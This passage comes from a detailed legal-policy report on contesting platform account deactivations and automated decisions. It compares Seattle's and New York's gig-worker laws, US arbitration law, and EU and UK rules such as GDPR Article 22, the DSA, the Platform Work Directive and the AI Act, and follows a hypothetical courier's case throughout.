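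The court decided only that the companies were unlikely to win, so its ruling doesn't end the lawsuit. The parties had agreed to a stay during the appeals, which probably paused the lawsuit rather than the ordinance, since the city's office has had enforcement powers since January 2025 and the companies have issued policies in response. Uber and Instacart asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and Seattle was opposing the request in June 2026 (Morse, 2026, *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*).

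### New York City's two laws

On 18 December 2025, New York's City Council approved two deactivation bills, Int. 1332 for delivery workers and another for Uber and Lyft drivers. The delivery bill passed 40 to 8, according to amNewYork's *'Unfair deactivation' ban bill designed to protect NYC rideshare drivers*, and Mayor Eric Adams did not veto it. He vetoed the ride-hail bill, but the Council overrode the veto in January 2026.

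As introduced in July 2025, Int. 1332 barred apps from deactivating couriers without "just cause" or a "bona fide economic reason" once they had completed a 30-day probation. Streetsblog NYC (2025) reported that companies would have to share the reason and try another form of discipline first. According to NELP, a workers' rights group that testified for the bill, companies would need a written policy and would have to give 14 days' notice, after which the two sides would try to resolve the dispute informally. If that failed, the case would go to a "deactivation appeal arbitration". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) would enforce the rules.

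Accounts of the final version differ. On the day of the vote, Streetsblog NYC (2025) reported a 120-day notice period before permanent removal. The longer period may apply only to some removals, or the Council may have changed the bill. The final version may also lack the arbitration step. *NYC Delivery Worker Pay Raise Takes Effect as Apps Face $5M Settlement* reports that couriers can seek an informal review or ask DCWP to investigate, and that the agency can order reinstatement and lost pay. That matches the procedure for ride-hail drivers in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 276* (2024), so the article may be describing that law by mistake.

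It is also unclear whether couriers can use the law yet. The article on the pay raise treats the protections as in force. But in November 2026, Lebowitz (2026) reported in *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* that Uber, Instacart and Amazon were suing over a law that "would force them to be more transparent" about removals. This is very probably the delivery law, and the wording suggests it hadn't taken effect. A courier in New York can ask DCWP which rules apply on the day their account is closed.

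Under Local Law 52, the ride-hail law, a company has to prove just cause for deactivating a driver by a preponderance of the evidence, and normally has to try progressive discipline first (Tenenbaum, 2026, *Uber and Lyft Sue NYC Over the Deactivation Law*). A driver can complain to DCWP or go to court, and a company that loses in court must pay the driver's lawyer. DCWP (2026) also proposed rules for an information packet that companies would give to deactivated drivers. Uber and Lyft sued to block the law before its planned start on 28 July 2026, so drivers can't count on it until the courts settle those cases.

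Legislators in Washington State, Minnesota and Colorado have also passed deactivation laws for ride-hail drivers, but those laws don't help a courier who only delivers meals.

### Arbitration under a city law

The arbitration in the original Int. 1332 is very different from contractual arbitration. The city would have set up the procedure, and the company couldn't have changed it by emailing couriers.

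| | Arbitration under a platform's contract | Arbitration in Int. 1332 as introduced | DCWP investigation under the ride-hail law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The company, in advance | The city, by law | The driver, after the closure |
| Who pays | The company pays most fees and the worker up to $350 under AAA workplace rules | City law decides, not the contract | Free for the driver |
| What the company must justify | Often very little, if it has sole discretion | Just cause or a genuine economic reason | Just cause or a genuine economic reason, which the company must prove |

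The last row affects the result most, because an arbitrator applying a just-cause rule has to ask whether the courier did anything wrong.

An agency can also act for many workers at once. In January 2026 DCWP directed Uber to reinstate close to 10,000 workers and announced more than $5 million in worker restitution and penalties from three delivery companies, according to NYC CLC, the city's labour federation. The Workers' Justice Project, which organises couriers, told amNewYork that it had filed over 1,000 appeals with Grubhub, DoorDash and Uber in four months and that the companies had ignored them.

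### The courier's case in each city

Suppose the courier works in Seattle and the platform closes the account immediately, treating the fraud score as evidence of egregious misconduct. The courier files an internal challenge the same day, asks for the records and sends a photograph of the disputed handover. The courier can bring a claim after 14 days and $1,400 in losses, compared with $6,000 under a contract with a 60-day notice period. The platform might argue that the contract's waiting period still applies, so the courier should also send the notice required by the contract on the first day.

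The courier can also complain to the labour office if the company didn't investigate or refused to provide its records. The office can act on those failures now, but a complaint that the company reached the wrong conclusion would have to wait until June 2027.

In New York, a courier who had finished the probation period could challenge the closure if the delivery law is in force. The ride-hail law lets companies remove drivers immediately for fraud but requires them to send written notice within five days. If the delivery law works the same way, the courier would learn the reason within a week. If DCWP found after 26 weeks that the closure was wrongful, lost earnings at $700 a week would come to $18,200.

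In both cities the courier should also claim the $640 separately, because an order to pay lost earnings may not include it.

### Safety, fraud and cost

Companies say these laws will keep dangerous people on their platforms. Company representative Perez-Desir told the Council that Int. 1332 would make it harder to remove "unsafe or dangerous actors" and would discourage customers from reporting them, according to Manhattan Voice's *NYC Council Proposes Due Process for Food Delivery Firings* (2025). Uber made a similar argument against the ride-hail law, adding that sharing riders' complaints with drivers would expose riders to retaliation.

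Ride-hailing does pose a danger to passengers. Tenenbaum notes that, as of 1 June 2026, Uber faced 3,571 lawsuits in one federal proceeding alleging sexual misconduct by drivers. But those suits predate New York's law, so they aren't evidence that notice or appeals make passengers less safe. Seattle's ordinance and New York's ride-hail law also let companies remove workers immediately for violence or harassment. Cases are harder when the company doesn't know whether the worker is dangerous, as with a disputed complaint, a low rating or an algorithmic flag. Withholding a complainant's name would partly address the concern about retaliation, although a driver may still guess who complained.

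Workers say the threat of deactivation is dangerous because it makes them ride recklessly to avoid late deliveries. At the Council hearing in September 2025, Goldstein, a company witness, replied that the company doesn't consider speed, only whether the worker followed the recommended route. Streetsblog NYC (2025) reported that this contradicted hours of testimony from couriers and city officials. The testimony shows what couriers believe, which is enough to affect how they ride, but it doesn't measure how many crashes a just-cause rule would prevent.

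The companies have a stronger case for speed on fraud, since 14 days' notice gives a thief 14 more days to steal. Seattle's exception reflects this argument, but it harms honest couriers who trigger the system. In the earlier example, the 9,900 couriers whose accounts were wrongly closed would lose about $13.9 million over two weeks without work. Letting everyone keep working during a two-week investigation would also give the 9,000 fraudsters two more weeks. If the investigation then cleared every honest courier, the platform would lose less from the delay than those couriers would save, unless each fraudster took more than $770 a week.

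That comparison favours the couriers somewhat, because other couriers would make some of the missed deliveries and earn the money. A platform could also limit its losses by capping order values during an investigation instead of closing the account.

Reviewing all 18,900 flagged accounts, at an hour each and $30 an hour, would cost $567,000, less than a tenth of what the honest couriers would lose in one week. Seattle also charges platforms 10 cents per order. These figures, some invented and some official, suggest that a large company could manage the cost, but a small platform with few staff might struggle with the paperwork. Since July 2025, Seattle has required companies to submit aggregated records every quarter, which may eventually provide better evidence than either side offered at the hearings.

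## Using contest rights in Europe and the UK

The courier's arbitration clause would probably have no effect in a platform's contract with a shopper in Madrid or Manchester. European consumer law stops most companies from making customers give up access to the courts in advance. Other European laws let people challenge an automated decision directly, regardless of the contract's terms. Couriers get little help from the consumer rules because they work through the app instead of buying from it, but the laws on automated decisions do cover them.

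### Why the clause rarely binds a consumer

The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 covers terms that a consumer had no chance to negotiate. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides at the consumer's expense. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally remains in force. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that restrict consumers to arbitration outside the ordinary legal rules and those that let a company change the terms without a valid reason stated in the contract.

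Elisa María Mostaza Claro had a mobile phone contract in Spain with an arbitration clause. When she ended the subscription early, the phone company took her to arbitration. She argued about the bill, never objected to the arbitration, and lost. She first argued that the clause was unfair when she asked a court to annul the award. In *Mostaza Claro* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice held that the Spanish court had to consider that argument anyway and annul the award if the clause was unfair. The court reasoned that consumers often don't know their rights.

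*Asturcom* (2009) went further. The consumer had ignored both the arbitration and the award of about €670, but the Court of Justice held that a judge asked to enforce such an award must raise unfairness unprompted if national law lets judges do so in similar cases. Under the American rule in *Rent-A-Center*, by contrast, a person who challenges the whole arbitration agreement but not its delegation clause can lose the chance to have a judge hear the argument.

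Under a 2013 directive on consumer disputes, an agreement made before a dispute arises to use an out-of-court procedure can't take away a consumer's right to sue. Consumers can also usually sue in their own country when a foreign company directs its business there.

The UK kept the 1993 test when it left the EU. Under its Arbitration Act 1996, an arbitration clause is automatically unfair to a consumer if the claim is for money and doesn't exceed £5,000. Above that amount, the judge applies the general test. A British shopper with the equivalent of $640 in a frozen gift-card balance could therefore go to court without having to argue that the clause is unfair.

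A company that wins an arbitration in America may also have trouble enforcing the award in Britain. Payward, which runs the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, won an award from a JAMS arbitrator in California against a British customer who had lost about £600,000 trading. In *Payward v Chechetkin* (2023), the High Court in London refused to enforce it. The arbitrator had disregarded British consumer and financial law, and the judge thought enforcing the award would undermine that law.

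The same rules on unfair terms can give users a right to be heard. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down the terms under which Facebook deleted posts and blocked accounts. It held that Facebook had to tell users when it removed a post and warn them before blocking an account. Facebook also had to give its reasons, let the user respond and then decide again. American courts, by contrast, have repeatedly enforced terms that gave a platform full discretion over accounts.

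### Sellers, couriers and employees

The 1993 directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession. Self-employed couriers and marketplace sellers are acting within theirs, so they depend on national rules, which vary a great deal. French law won't enforce an arbitration clause against someone who agreed to it outside their professional activity, but this doesn't protect the courier. In Italy, an arbitration clause in standard terms needs the other side's specific written approval, even in a contract between businesses.

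Employees are in a stronger position in many countries. British law generally voids contract terms that stop employees from taking statutory claims to an employment tribunal. The same rule protects "workers", a category between employee and contractor. The UK Supreme Court held in *Uber v Aslam* (2021) that Uber's drivers were workers. Two years later it held that Deliveroo's riders were not in an employment relationship for the purposes of trade union rights, mainly because they could send someone else to do the delivery. British meal couriers may therefore lack the access to tribunals that the rule protects for Uber drivers.

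The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation covers sellers and other businesses that reach consumers through an online marketplace or similar service. A platform that restricts or suspends such a business must give its reasons by the time the decision takes effect. It must normally give 30 days' notice before ending the service altogether, although it can skip the notice after repeated violations. Larger platforms must run a free complaints system and name mediators who can help settle disputes. Mediation binds neither side until both agree, and it doesn't remove the right to sue. A courier whom the platform pays to deliver its own orders isn't clearly a "business user" under the regulation.

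### The right to human intervention under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies the same rules to shoppers, sellers and couriers. Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

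The courier can use this right as follows:

1. Write to the platform, asking whether software made the decision alone, what data it used and how the system reached its result.
2. In the same letter, ask for a person to reconsider, and attach the photograph of the handover.
3. Wait for a reply, which is due within a month, or within three months if the platform explains that the request is complex.
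4. If the answer is inadequate, complain to the national data protection authority, go to court, or do both.

At $700 a week, the courier would lose about $3,000 in the first month of waiting and $9,100 over three months. The platform's terms can't remove the right to contest the decision. It is less settled whether an arbitration clause could send a self-employed courier's compensation claim to an arbitrator. A complaint to the authority avoids that problem.

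Platforms often answer that a person was involved. The Court of Justice considered a version of this argument in *SCHUFA* (2023). A German bank had refused a woman a loan because of her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would be responsible for explaining the result, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if the person affected never invokes it.

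The ruling concerns a score that one company passes to another, so it fits a platform that buys fraud scores from a vendor. When a platform scores its own couriers, the same reasoning suggests looking at what its reviewers do. In the earlier example, reviewers overturned 8,370 of the 18,900 flags (44%), so their review was clearly not a formality. If they had overturned only 1%, a courier could argue that the score had determined the decision.

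The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had assessed the role of human reviewers in the same way eight months before *SCHUFA*. Uber had deactivated drivers in the UK and Portugal for alleged fraud and said that members of a specialist team had examined each case. On 4 April 2023 the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown what the reviewers knew or how they had weighed the evidence, and no one had spoken to the drivers. In a companion case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court found that software had calculated drivers' fraud probability scores and allocated their trips.

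The court ordered the companies to explain the main factors behind the automated decisions and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to refuse. Uber's explanation was inadequate, and in October 2023 a lower court ordered it to pay about €584,000 in penalties. The drivers, who had begun their cases in 2020, won information, which is only a step towards getting an account back. An American arbitrator could easily have accepted a manager's statement from Uber instead.

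*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled how much a company has to explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found her a bad risk. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the system had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an account of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed material to the authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. The courier could use this ruling to learn, for example, that the closure depended on one GPS trace. The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation.

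### The €825 million fine on Uber

The largest penalty under Article 22 came from a complaint against Uber by French drivers. An association representing more than 170 of them complained in 2020, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, and it fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026.

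The case concerned events between 2018 and 2022. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, reports that Uber's software temporarily closed accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed some with persistently low ratings. The Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations.

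Uber has appealed. In Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company denies ever automating a permanent deactivation and calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That number excludes the other four years and every suspension for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many people the software affected. Uber also said the fraud suspensions were usually brief, but a driver suspended for a week by mistake would still lose a week's income.

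The fine shows that a regulator can treat the suspension itself as the violation, without deciding whether each driver cheated. None of the money goes to the drivers, but PersonalData.io, the Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Sterling that it is preparing a class action for compensation. Any payment would come more than six years after the original complaint.

The fine doesn't close a gap in Article 22. If a person with real authority examines a case, the decision is no longer solely automated, so the courier can't contest it under Article 22 even if that person makes a mistake. The courier could still ask for the data and demand that the platform correct anything inaccurate.

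### Sellers, creators and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers platforms' decisions about content and accounts, whether software or a person made them. It applies when a platform decides that something a user provided is illegal or breaks its terms. That fits a creator whose video the platform removes or a seller whose listings it judges to be counterfeit. It fits poorly for the courier, whose account was closed over conduct on the road. The DSA doesn't apply in the UK.

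Suppose a marketplace wrongly decides that a Berlin seller's handmade bags are counterfeit, suspends the account and stops a payment of €640. The seller can then go through these stages:

1. **Statement of reasons.** The platform must set out the facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, the law or term it applied, and how to challenge the decision.
2. **Internal complaint.** The seller has at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and software can't decide it alone.
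3. **Out-of-court dispute body.** The seller can take the dispute to any body that a national regulator has certified for that kind of case.
4. **Court.** The seller can sue at any stage, including while the dispute body is considering the case.

The smallest platforms don't have to offer the complaints system or the dispute bodies.

A Dutch user, Danny Mekić, sued X over its duty to give reasons after it quietly restricted his account. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X's vague explanations had breached the DSA. In a separate ruling, it found that X had breached the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Mekić began both cases as small claims in his own country, whereas X's terms now require other users to bring disputes in Texas.

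### The dispute bodies and American arbitration

A certified body must be independent of the platforms and have expertise in the disputes it takes. It has 90 days to decide, or 180 if the case is very complex. The process formally resembles the consumer arbitration that American platforms describe as fast and cheap, but the law gives the user nearly all the choices that an American contract gives the company.

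| | Out-of-court body under the DSA | Arbitration under a US platform contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The user, after the decision | Either side, under a clause the user accepted in advance |
| Who chooses the organisation | The user, from the certified bodies | The company, in the contract |
| Who pays | The platform, while the user pays nothing or a token amount | The company pays most, and the user up to $350 under the AAA's workplace rules |
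| Is the result binding? | No | Yes, and a court can overturn it only on narrow grounds |
| Can the user still sue? | Yes, at any stage | Usually only in small-claims court |
| Time to a decision | 90 days, or up to 180 | A median of 17 months for AAA workplace awards in 2025 |

The platform must engage with the dispute body in good faith, but it can lawfully decline to follow the ruling. An arbitration award for €640 is an enforceable debt, whereas a user may have to go to court if the platform rejects a dispute body's ruling. The weaker procedure may be enough to get a post restored, because a platform loses little by restoring one post, but it may not be enough to recover a large sum of money.

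Filing in bulk also puts less pressure on companies in Europe than in the United States. When Appeals Centre Europe opened in 2024, it charged the platform €95 per case, so 5,000 disputes would cost €475,000. An American company facing 5,000 consumer demands would pay about $3.1 million by the time the AAA had appointed arbitrators.

Few people use these bodies. According to the European Commission, they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Even ten times that number of disputes would be less than one for every 2,000 internal complaints for which large platforms disclosed outcomes in the following half-year.

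Platforms sent Appeals Centre Europe so little material that only about 1% of the people who brought it an eligible dispute over a suspended account won a ruling based on the evidence. Users win far more often by default, but a default ruling doesn't show that the platform reopened the account.

A platform that ignores a default ruling risks an investigation by its regulator, which can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the DSA. But the regulator would have to show that the platform had not engaged in good faith. A platform's failure to send evidence in thousands of cases would be strong initial evidence of that.

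### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is the law that best fits the courier's case. Its rules on automated management cover self-employed workers as well as employees, and decisions that software supports as well as those it makes. Workers therefore keep the right to a review even when a human has signed off on the decision, which closes the gap in Article 22 of the GDPR.

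Only a human may suspend, restrict or close a worker's account. If an automated system took or supported such a decision, or a refusal to pay for completed work, the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can discuss the decision with a contact person who has the training and authority to do so. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise written answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

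Under these rules, the fraud score could prompt a closure but couldn't close the account automatically, and the courier could challenge the loss of the account and of the $640 in one letter. Two weeks of waiting would cost $1,400, compared with about $3,000 for a month under the GDPR. Courts could order the platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information. The directive also presumes that people are employees when the platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise, and in many countries an arbitration clause signed in advance doesn't bind an employee.

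A directive has to become national law before a courier can rely on it against a private company. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and most governments missed it. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) counted three countries that had adopted the necessary laws (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, written for Human Rights Watch. Two days after it, Haász (2026) added Lithuania in a Hungarian report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, bringing the total to four of 27 member states.

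Other countries have partly implemented the law. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have met some of the requirements, according to Haász. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft, and France's labour minister had said the country would be late. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that trade unions fear some governments will use the change to weaken existing protections.

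Governments that miss the deadline can be fined, but the process is slow. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers. Meanwhile, a courier in Berlin can ask a German court to interpret existing law, as far as its wording allows, in line with the Platform Work Directive, and may be able to claim compensation from the state for losses the delay caused. Neither route is a quick way to reopen an account. Article 22 of the GDPR remains the courier's most useful right because the GDPR applies without national legislation.

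### What the digital omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify several digital laws. It would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of situations in which companies may decide by software alone. A decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would have helped a platform argue that closing accounts automatically is part of running a delivery service.

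National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights group EDRi, found in March that the first Council draft appeared to have dropped them. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note by the presidency, is consistent with this, as it listed the remaining GDPR changes without mentioning automated decisions. The presidency argued in the note that simplification shouldn't revise the law's core principles.

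The same note described new criteria for refusing "excessive" requests for personal data. Some governments wanted companies to be able to refuse requests they had reasonable grounds to believe were excessive or abusive. The presidency warned that this would lower the company's burden of proof and lead to more disputes, but left the wording in brackets for discussion. For couriers, this could matter as much as Article 22. If 5,000 of them requested their fraud scores through the same law firm, a platform might call the requests abusive, and without the scores the couriers would struggle to contest the platform's decisions.

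The package would also repeal the platform-to-business regulation, according to the title of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026). The Commission gave overlap with newer laws as its reason, but proposed to keep the rules on account restrictions and complaints until the end of 2032. The presidency's draft also kept some provisions, with a review every three years. Sellers would therefore probably keep their right to be given reasons for now. Later they would depend on the DSA, which covers some suspensions, such as those for late dispatch, less clearly than the older regulation does.

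None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, and White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament would follow. Negotiators could still restore the Commission's version of Article 22.

### The UK's new rules on automated decisions

The UK has already made a change similar to the one the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Companies may now make significant decisions by software alone on most lawful grounds, without showing that the decision is necessary for a contract or that the person consented. Strict limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

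The company must instead tell the person about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the outcome. These safeguards overlap with what Article 22 required, so a British courier can still make the platform review its decision. But software can lawfully act before a human is involved in many more cases. A courier whose account closes on Monday has no right under this law to a human decision before losing that week's $700.

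The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". This helps a courier if a reviewer approved the automated decision without reading the case, and it reflects the Amsterdam court's approach. But it leaves the same gap as the European rule. If Uber's staff really do review every British case, as the company promises on its website, the safeguards don't apply. A driver whom a careful reviewer wrongly judges to be a fraud then has to rely on the contract, employment law or the right to correct inaccurate data.

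Since June 2026, British companies have also had to run a procedure for complaints about how they use personal data. They must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days and then deal with it without undue delay. A platform could meet the 30-day deadline with an automatic email, and the law sets no fixed deadline for answering a courier's complaint.

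## Writing a contestability rule that a contract cannot defeat

A courier in Europe can demand human review because legislation grants that right and the platform's terms can't remove it. An American state can pass similar legislation, but the Federal Arbitration Act limits how people can enforce it. If the state leaves each courier to sue for the right, a platform with a valid arbitration clause can send every suit to a private arbitrator. Besides the five parts of contestability, anyone drafting or judging a rule on automated decisions therefore needs to consider whether a contract can block its enforcement.

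### What a state can't do under the FAA

In *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017), two women held powers of attorney for relatives in a Kentucky nursing home and signed arbitration agreements on their behalf. After the relatives died, their estates sued over their care. Kentucky's highest court refused to enforce the agreements, holding that a power of attorney must specifically mention the right to give up a jury trial. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule, seven to one. Justice Kagan wrote that the FAA displaces any state rule that singles out arbitration, including one that doesn't mention arbitration but targets its defining features, such as the absence of a jury.

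California's Assembly Bill 51 of 2019 instead penalised employers who made workers give up the right to sue under state employment law as a condition of getting or keeping a job. To avoid conflict with the FAA, the legislature left signed agreements enforceable. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held, two to one, that the FAA displaced the law anyway, which means a state can't penalise a company for making an agreement that the FAA bars the state from voiding.

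Milder measures have failed too. Montana required notice of an arbitration clause in underlined capitals on a contract's first page, and the Supreme Court struck down that requirement in *Doctor's Associates v. Casarotto* (1996).

A state also cannot require a public tribunal to hear the dispute first. In *Preston v. Ferrer* (2008), the Supreme Court held that an arbitration agreement took precedence over a California law that sent certain fee disputes between performers and their representatives to the state's Labor Commissioner. The Court distinguished *Waffle House*, where the EEOC was bringing its own case, because the commissioner would have been judging a dispute between two other parties.

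None of these rulings concerned a duty to tell people about a decision or to have someone review it. A state can still regulate what a platform does to an account.

### Choices for the drafter

The FAA is least likely to preempt duties that apply before any dispute. A state can require every platform that closes an account to send notice, give reasons and offer human review. A platform breaks the law as soon as it fails to send notice, whether or not the courier cheated, and an agency can prove the violation from the platform's own records. As in Seattle, such duties also give an arbitrator a standard to apply besides the sole-discretion clause. But a company can satisfy these procedural duties with a template email and a reviewer who approves every closure.

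The drafter should also void contract terms that waive the duty or cap liability for breaking it, since a $100 cap, for example, would leave little to enforce. California's privacy law voids such terms, along with waivers of representative actions. The FAA probably overrides the ban on representative-action waivers where it would undo an arbitration clause, but not the rest of the provision.

An agency can enforce such duties whatever the contract says, but it may not have the staff. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, its new law on automated decisions, gives the Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the work needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, or about 830 hours a year. At that rate, spending an hour on each of the 9,900 wrongly closed accounts in the earlier example would take almost 12 years. The department has other lawyers and would look for patterns instead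 of single cases. Still, a statute that relies on one agency should let it order repayment for everyone affected.

Private suits on the state's behalf, like those under California's Private Attorneys General Act, add enforcers at little public cost. After *Viking River*, however, a company can still use an arbitration clause against part of such a suit. A legislature could try to avoid this by letting an organisation such as a workers' centre sue, since it has no contract with the platform and so never accepted an arbitration clause. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on that design. Paying the penalties to the state makes the case look most clearly like the state's own, but it leaves couriers without compensation.

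A neutral forum paid for by the platform, modeled on Europe's dispute bodies, would suit small claims. Appeals Centre Europe charged €95 a case when it opened. At that price, all 18,900 flagged couriers could get an outside decision for about €1.8 million. *Preston* makes it risky for a state to impose a binding forum, because the forum would decide a dispute that the contract assigns to an arbitrator. The city-run arbitration that New York's Council first considered for couriers might have met the same objection. A non-binding forum avoids most of the risk, but a platform could ignore its ruling and keep the $640.

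Only Congress can remove the obstacle completely, as it did in 2022 for sexual harassment and assault. A federal exception for automated decisions would restore access to both courts and class actions, but it wouldn't give the courier stronger legal grounds. Companies might also stop paying for arbitration, which would hurt people whose small claims don't fit a class action.

Publishing appeal data costs little and doesn't depend on anyone suing. But a reversal rate depends on who appeals, so a better rule would make the platform recheck a random sample of closures and publish the result. If 52% of closures were wrong, a sample of 400 would normally give an estimate within five percentage points of that. At an hour per closure and $30 an hour, the recheck would cost $12,000. The drafter should ask for numbers, not opinions, because in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit found that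 parts of a California reporting law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies describe their policies on contested subjects such as hate speech.

The drafter's remaining choice is whether to keep the account or the money available during the review. Suppose a platform had to release held pay after 14 days unless a reviewer had confirmed the fraud. With the reviewers in the earlier example, the platform would release about $5.1 million to honest couriers and $288,000 to fraudsters. Keeping accounts open costs the platform more, so a drafter might require it only for disputes over lateness or ratings and, like Seattle, allow immediate suspension for suspected theft.

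### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's right to an explanation is a useful test case because it covers one of the five parts and little else. Under the official text of *Article 86* on the AI Act Service Desk, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system from the Act's Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

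Annex III includes managing workers and access to self-employment, so the article should cover the closure of a courier's account. It applies only where no other EU law gives the same right, and the GDPR often does. *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, identifies the gap the article fills as decisions in which software advised and a person also took part. But a company can avoid the article by arguing that its system does only a narrow or preparatory task and so isn't high-risk.

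Article 86 doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider a decision. A person who spots a breach of the Act in the explanation can complain to a national authority under Article 85. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends official guidelines that treat explanation and complaint as one process. BEUC also wants companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain.

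The start date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. A consumer manual from Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave it as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, shows the requirements for Annex III systems moving to 2 December 2027 while the general start date stays the same. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which made the change, postpones only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter.

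On a literal reading, the right has applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed, so a company can argue that nothing legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts most systems in service before that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A platform could keep an older fraud model outside Article 86 for years, and would probably argue that routine retraining isn't a change of design.

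### Colorado's act after the 2026 session

Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May (Mayer Brown, *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The old act would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, while the new one concentrates on notice and review. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

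A company must give notice before it uses software that materially influences an important decision, though a prominent public posting is enough. Within 30 days of deciding against someone, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The person can then ask the company to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision.

The act defines human review as review by someone with training, authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". But the company must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the act sets no deadline for it. The right to correct data doesn't cover predictions or scores.

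Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a curable violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The act creates no new right to sue and doesn't mention arbitration.

It also leaves out many platform decisions. Content moderation is exempt, and the employment provisions cover only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. Another exemption covers technologies used for "fraud prevention", followed by a list of examples that ends with controls "required under state or federal law". If those last words limit the whole exemption, it covers only legally required fraud checks, but if they limit only the examples, it covers every fraud model. The second reading fits the grammar better, and it is worse for the courier.

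### California's appeal exception

California's rules on automated decision-making technology, adopted under its privacy law, start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that the rules apply only to businesses covered by that law, which excludes many small companies but few large platforms. They cover decisions about independent contractors, including suspension and termination.

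The rules apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business must give notice beforehand, explain on request how the system reached its output about the person, and let people opt out of the automated decision. It does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it alongside the evidence the person submits, and have authority to change the decision.

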